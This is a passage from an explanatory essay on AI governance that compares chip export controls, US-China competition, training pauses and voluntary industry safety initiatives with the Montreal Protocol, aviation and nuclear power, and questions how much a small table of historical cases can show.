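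Advanced chips could give governments similar leverage over AI. One Dutch company, ASML, makes nearly all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the chips. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) cites a 2023 plan by Robert Trager and colleagues to use this leverage. An international body would certify countries that enforced common standards. Certified countries could refuse to sell AI chips to the others, and could ban imports of goods that relied on uncertified AI.

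The import ban would be hard to enforce. Members of the Montreal Protocol banned imports of goods that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators, from countries outside the treaty. In 1993 they decided that a similar ban was not feasible for goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards. A customs officer cannot tell whether a factory cleaned a circuit board with CFCs, and would find it even harder to tell which AI model wrote a piece of software.

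A country could escape the Montreal Protocol's trade limits by joining the treaty. The United States already restricts China's access to some advanced chips, but those controls are designed to keep China behind, and China cannot get them lifted by agreeing to a rule. They may therefore slow Chinese developers without giving them a reason to restrain themselves. To work like the treaty, the controls would have to loosen when China followed an agreed rule.

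Chip limits also do nothing about models that already exist. Chinese developers publish the weights of some of their strongest models, and anyone who has downloaded a copy can keep using it. A treaty could restrict only the training of later models.

In a passage that StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei wrote that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If the lead is nine months and American developers halve their pace, Chinese developers who keep going at full speed will catch up in 18 months. They might take longer if they depend on copying American advances.

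Because the lead is so short, Lifland and his colleagues think an agreement with China is probably necessary. They want the United States to pause AI research first, to gain time and show China that it is serious. If negotiations failed, they would have the United States resume research as slowly as it could without losing to China. Amodei rejects a pause because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. He wants to keep the chip controls while cooperating on safety, and has welcomed White House steps toward an incident-reporting hotline with China.

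Safeguards spread across borders more easily. European rules apply to foreign developers that sell in Europe, and the Emirati company G42 has published a safety framework. A developer also loses little by securing and testing its models if a foreign rival does neither.

### Whether the restraint lasts

SC Johnson had no reason to go back to CFCs once it had reformulated its sprays, and DuPont had built plants to make substitutes. An AI developer that has built a more secure data center is similarly unlikely to dismantle it. But monitoring costs money every day, and a company can quietly reduce it.

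A training delay is harder to sustain because the developer has to decide whether to delay again with each new model, when its rivals may be closer and its investors less patient. Anthropic promised to pause if its safeguards were inadequate, but withdrew the promise less than two and a half years later, before the promise had required it to stop training.

### Lessons from aviation and nuclear power

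In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) drew eight lessons from aviation and nuclear power, where they found that industry groups had been key to improving safety. They concluded that voluntary initiatives could also be important for AI and made recommendations to bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers.

The aviation and nuclear power industries both organized after accidents. MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the US government, traces the safety partnership between aviation companies and regulators to a series of crashes from 1994 to 1996. American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Lessons Learned from "Lessons Learned"* credits INPO and its international counterpart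 with important functions, but both organizations work alongside government regulators.

The airline and nuclear cases are better precedents for safeguards than for slower training. Airlines and nuclear operators learned to share information about faults, but they did not agree to hold back a more powerful product. Most American electric utilities also had local monopolies when INPO began, so an operator could share a safety method without losing customers to its neighbor. AI developers can share safety methods too, but they compete on how capable their models are.

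Aviation also shows how a voluntary program can go wrong. AeroSafety World (2008) reported concerns in Congress that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had become too close to the airlines. Critics said the agency had let airlines escape penalties by voluntarily disclosing violations, even when they didn't fix the underlying problems.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes some researchers who treat the FAA and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission as models for an AI regulator, and others who look to nuclear liability law. That law often makes the plant operator liable for an accident, caps the damages it can owe, and requires insurance or a government guarantee. Trout, who proposes compulsory insurance, is in the second group.

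Amodei wants an AI regulator modeled on the FAA, but thinks the most powerful systems may eventually need controls closer to those on nuclear materials. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) describes two weaknesses in comparisons with aviation and medicine. AI capabilities change quickly, so tests before release have to measure something that keeps changing, and experts disagree more about what to measure than about whether an aircraft is fit to fly.

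Loke's cases suggest that voluntary rules often come first and laws follow. After scientists at the 1975 Asilomar conference agreed on precautions for genetic engineering, the US National Institutes of Health made those precautions a condition of its funding. But the government's later guidance on synthetic DNA was weaker than either of the industry's two standards.

### How far to trust the table

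Six historical cases are too few to show which of nine conditions matter. Only two conditions match the outcomes in the last row of the table: whether outsiders can check compliance and whether the commitment lasts. The first match makes sense, since a government has trouble enforcing a rule when it can't check compliance. The second is partly circular, because in several cases the law made the restraint last.

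But even that match could easily be luck. If someone marked four of the six cases "yes" at random, the marks would match the four that led to a binding rule one time in 15. With nine independent conditions marked this way, the chance of at least one match is 46 percent.

Anyone who fills in such a table also knows how the historical cases ended, which can influence the entries. Loke rated 20 possible cases for their similarity to AI after spending an hour or two on each, and called the ratings highly subjective. Many of the six cases Loke then studied came from biotechnology, so they may reflect the habits of one field.

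Two cases outside the table suggest that restraint doesn't spread just because it is easy to verify. Anyone could see whether a drugstore sold cigarettes, but CVS's main competitors kept selling tobacco after CVS stopped. Anyone could test whether Chrome blocked third-party cookies, but Google abandoned its plan to block them. Embedded evaluators could likewise make an agreement to slow AI training enforceable without giving any developer a reason to sign it.
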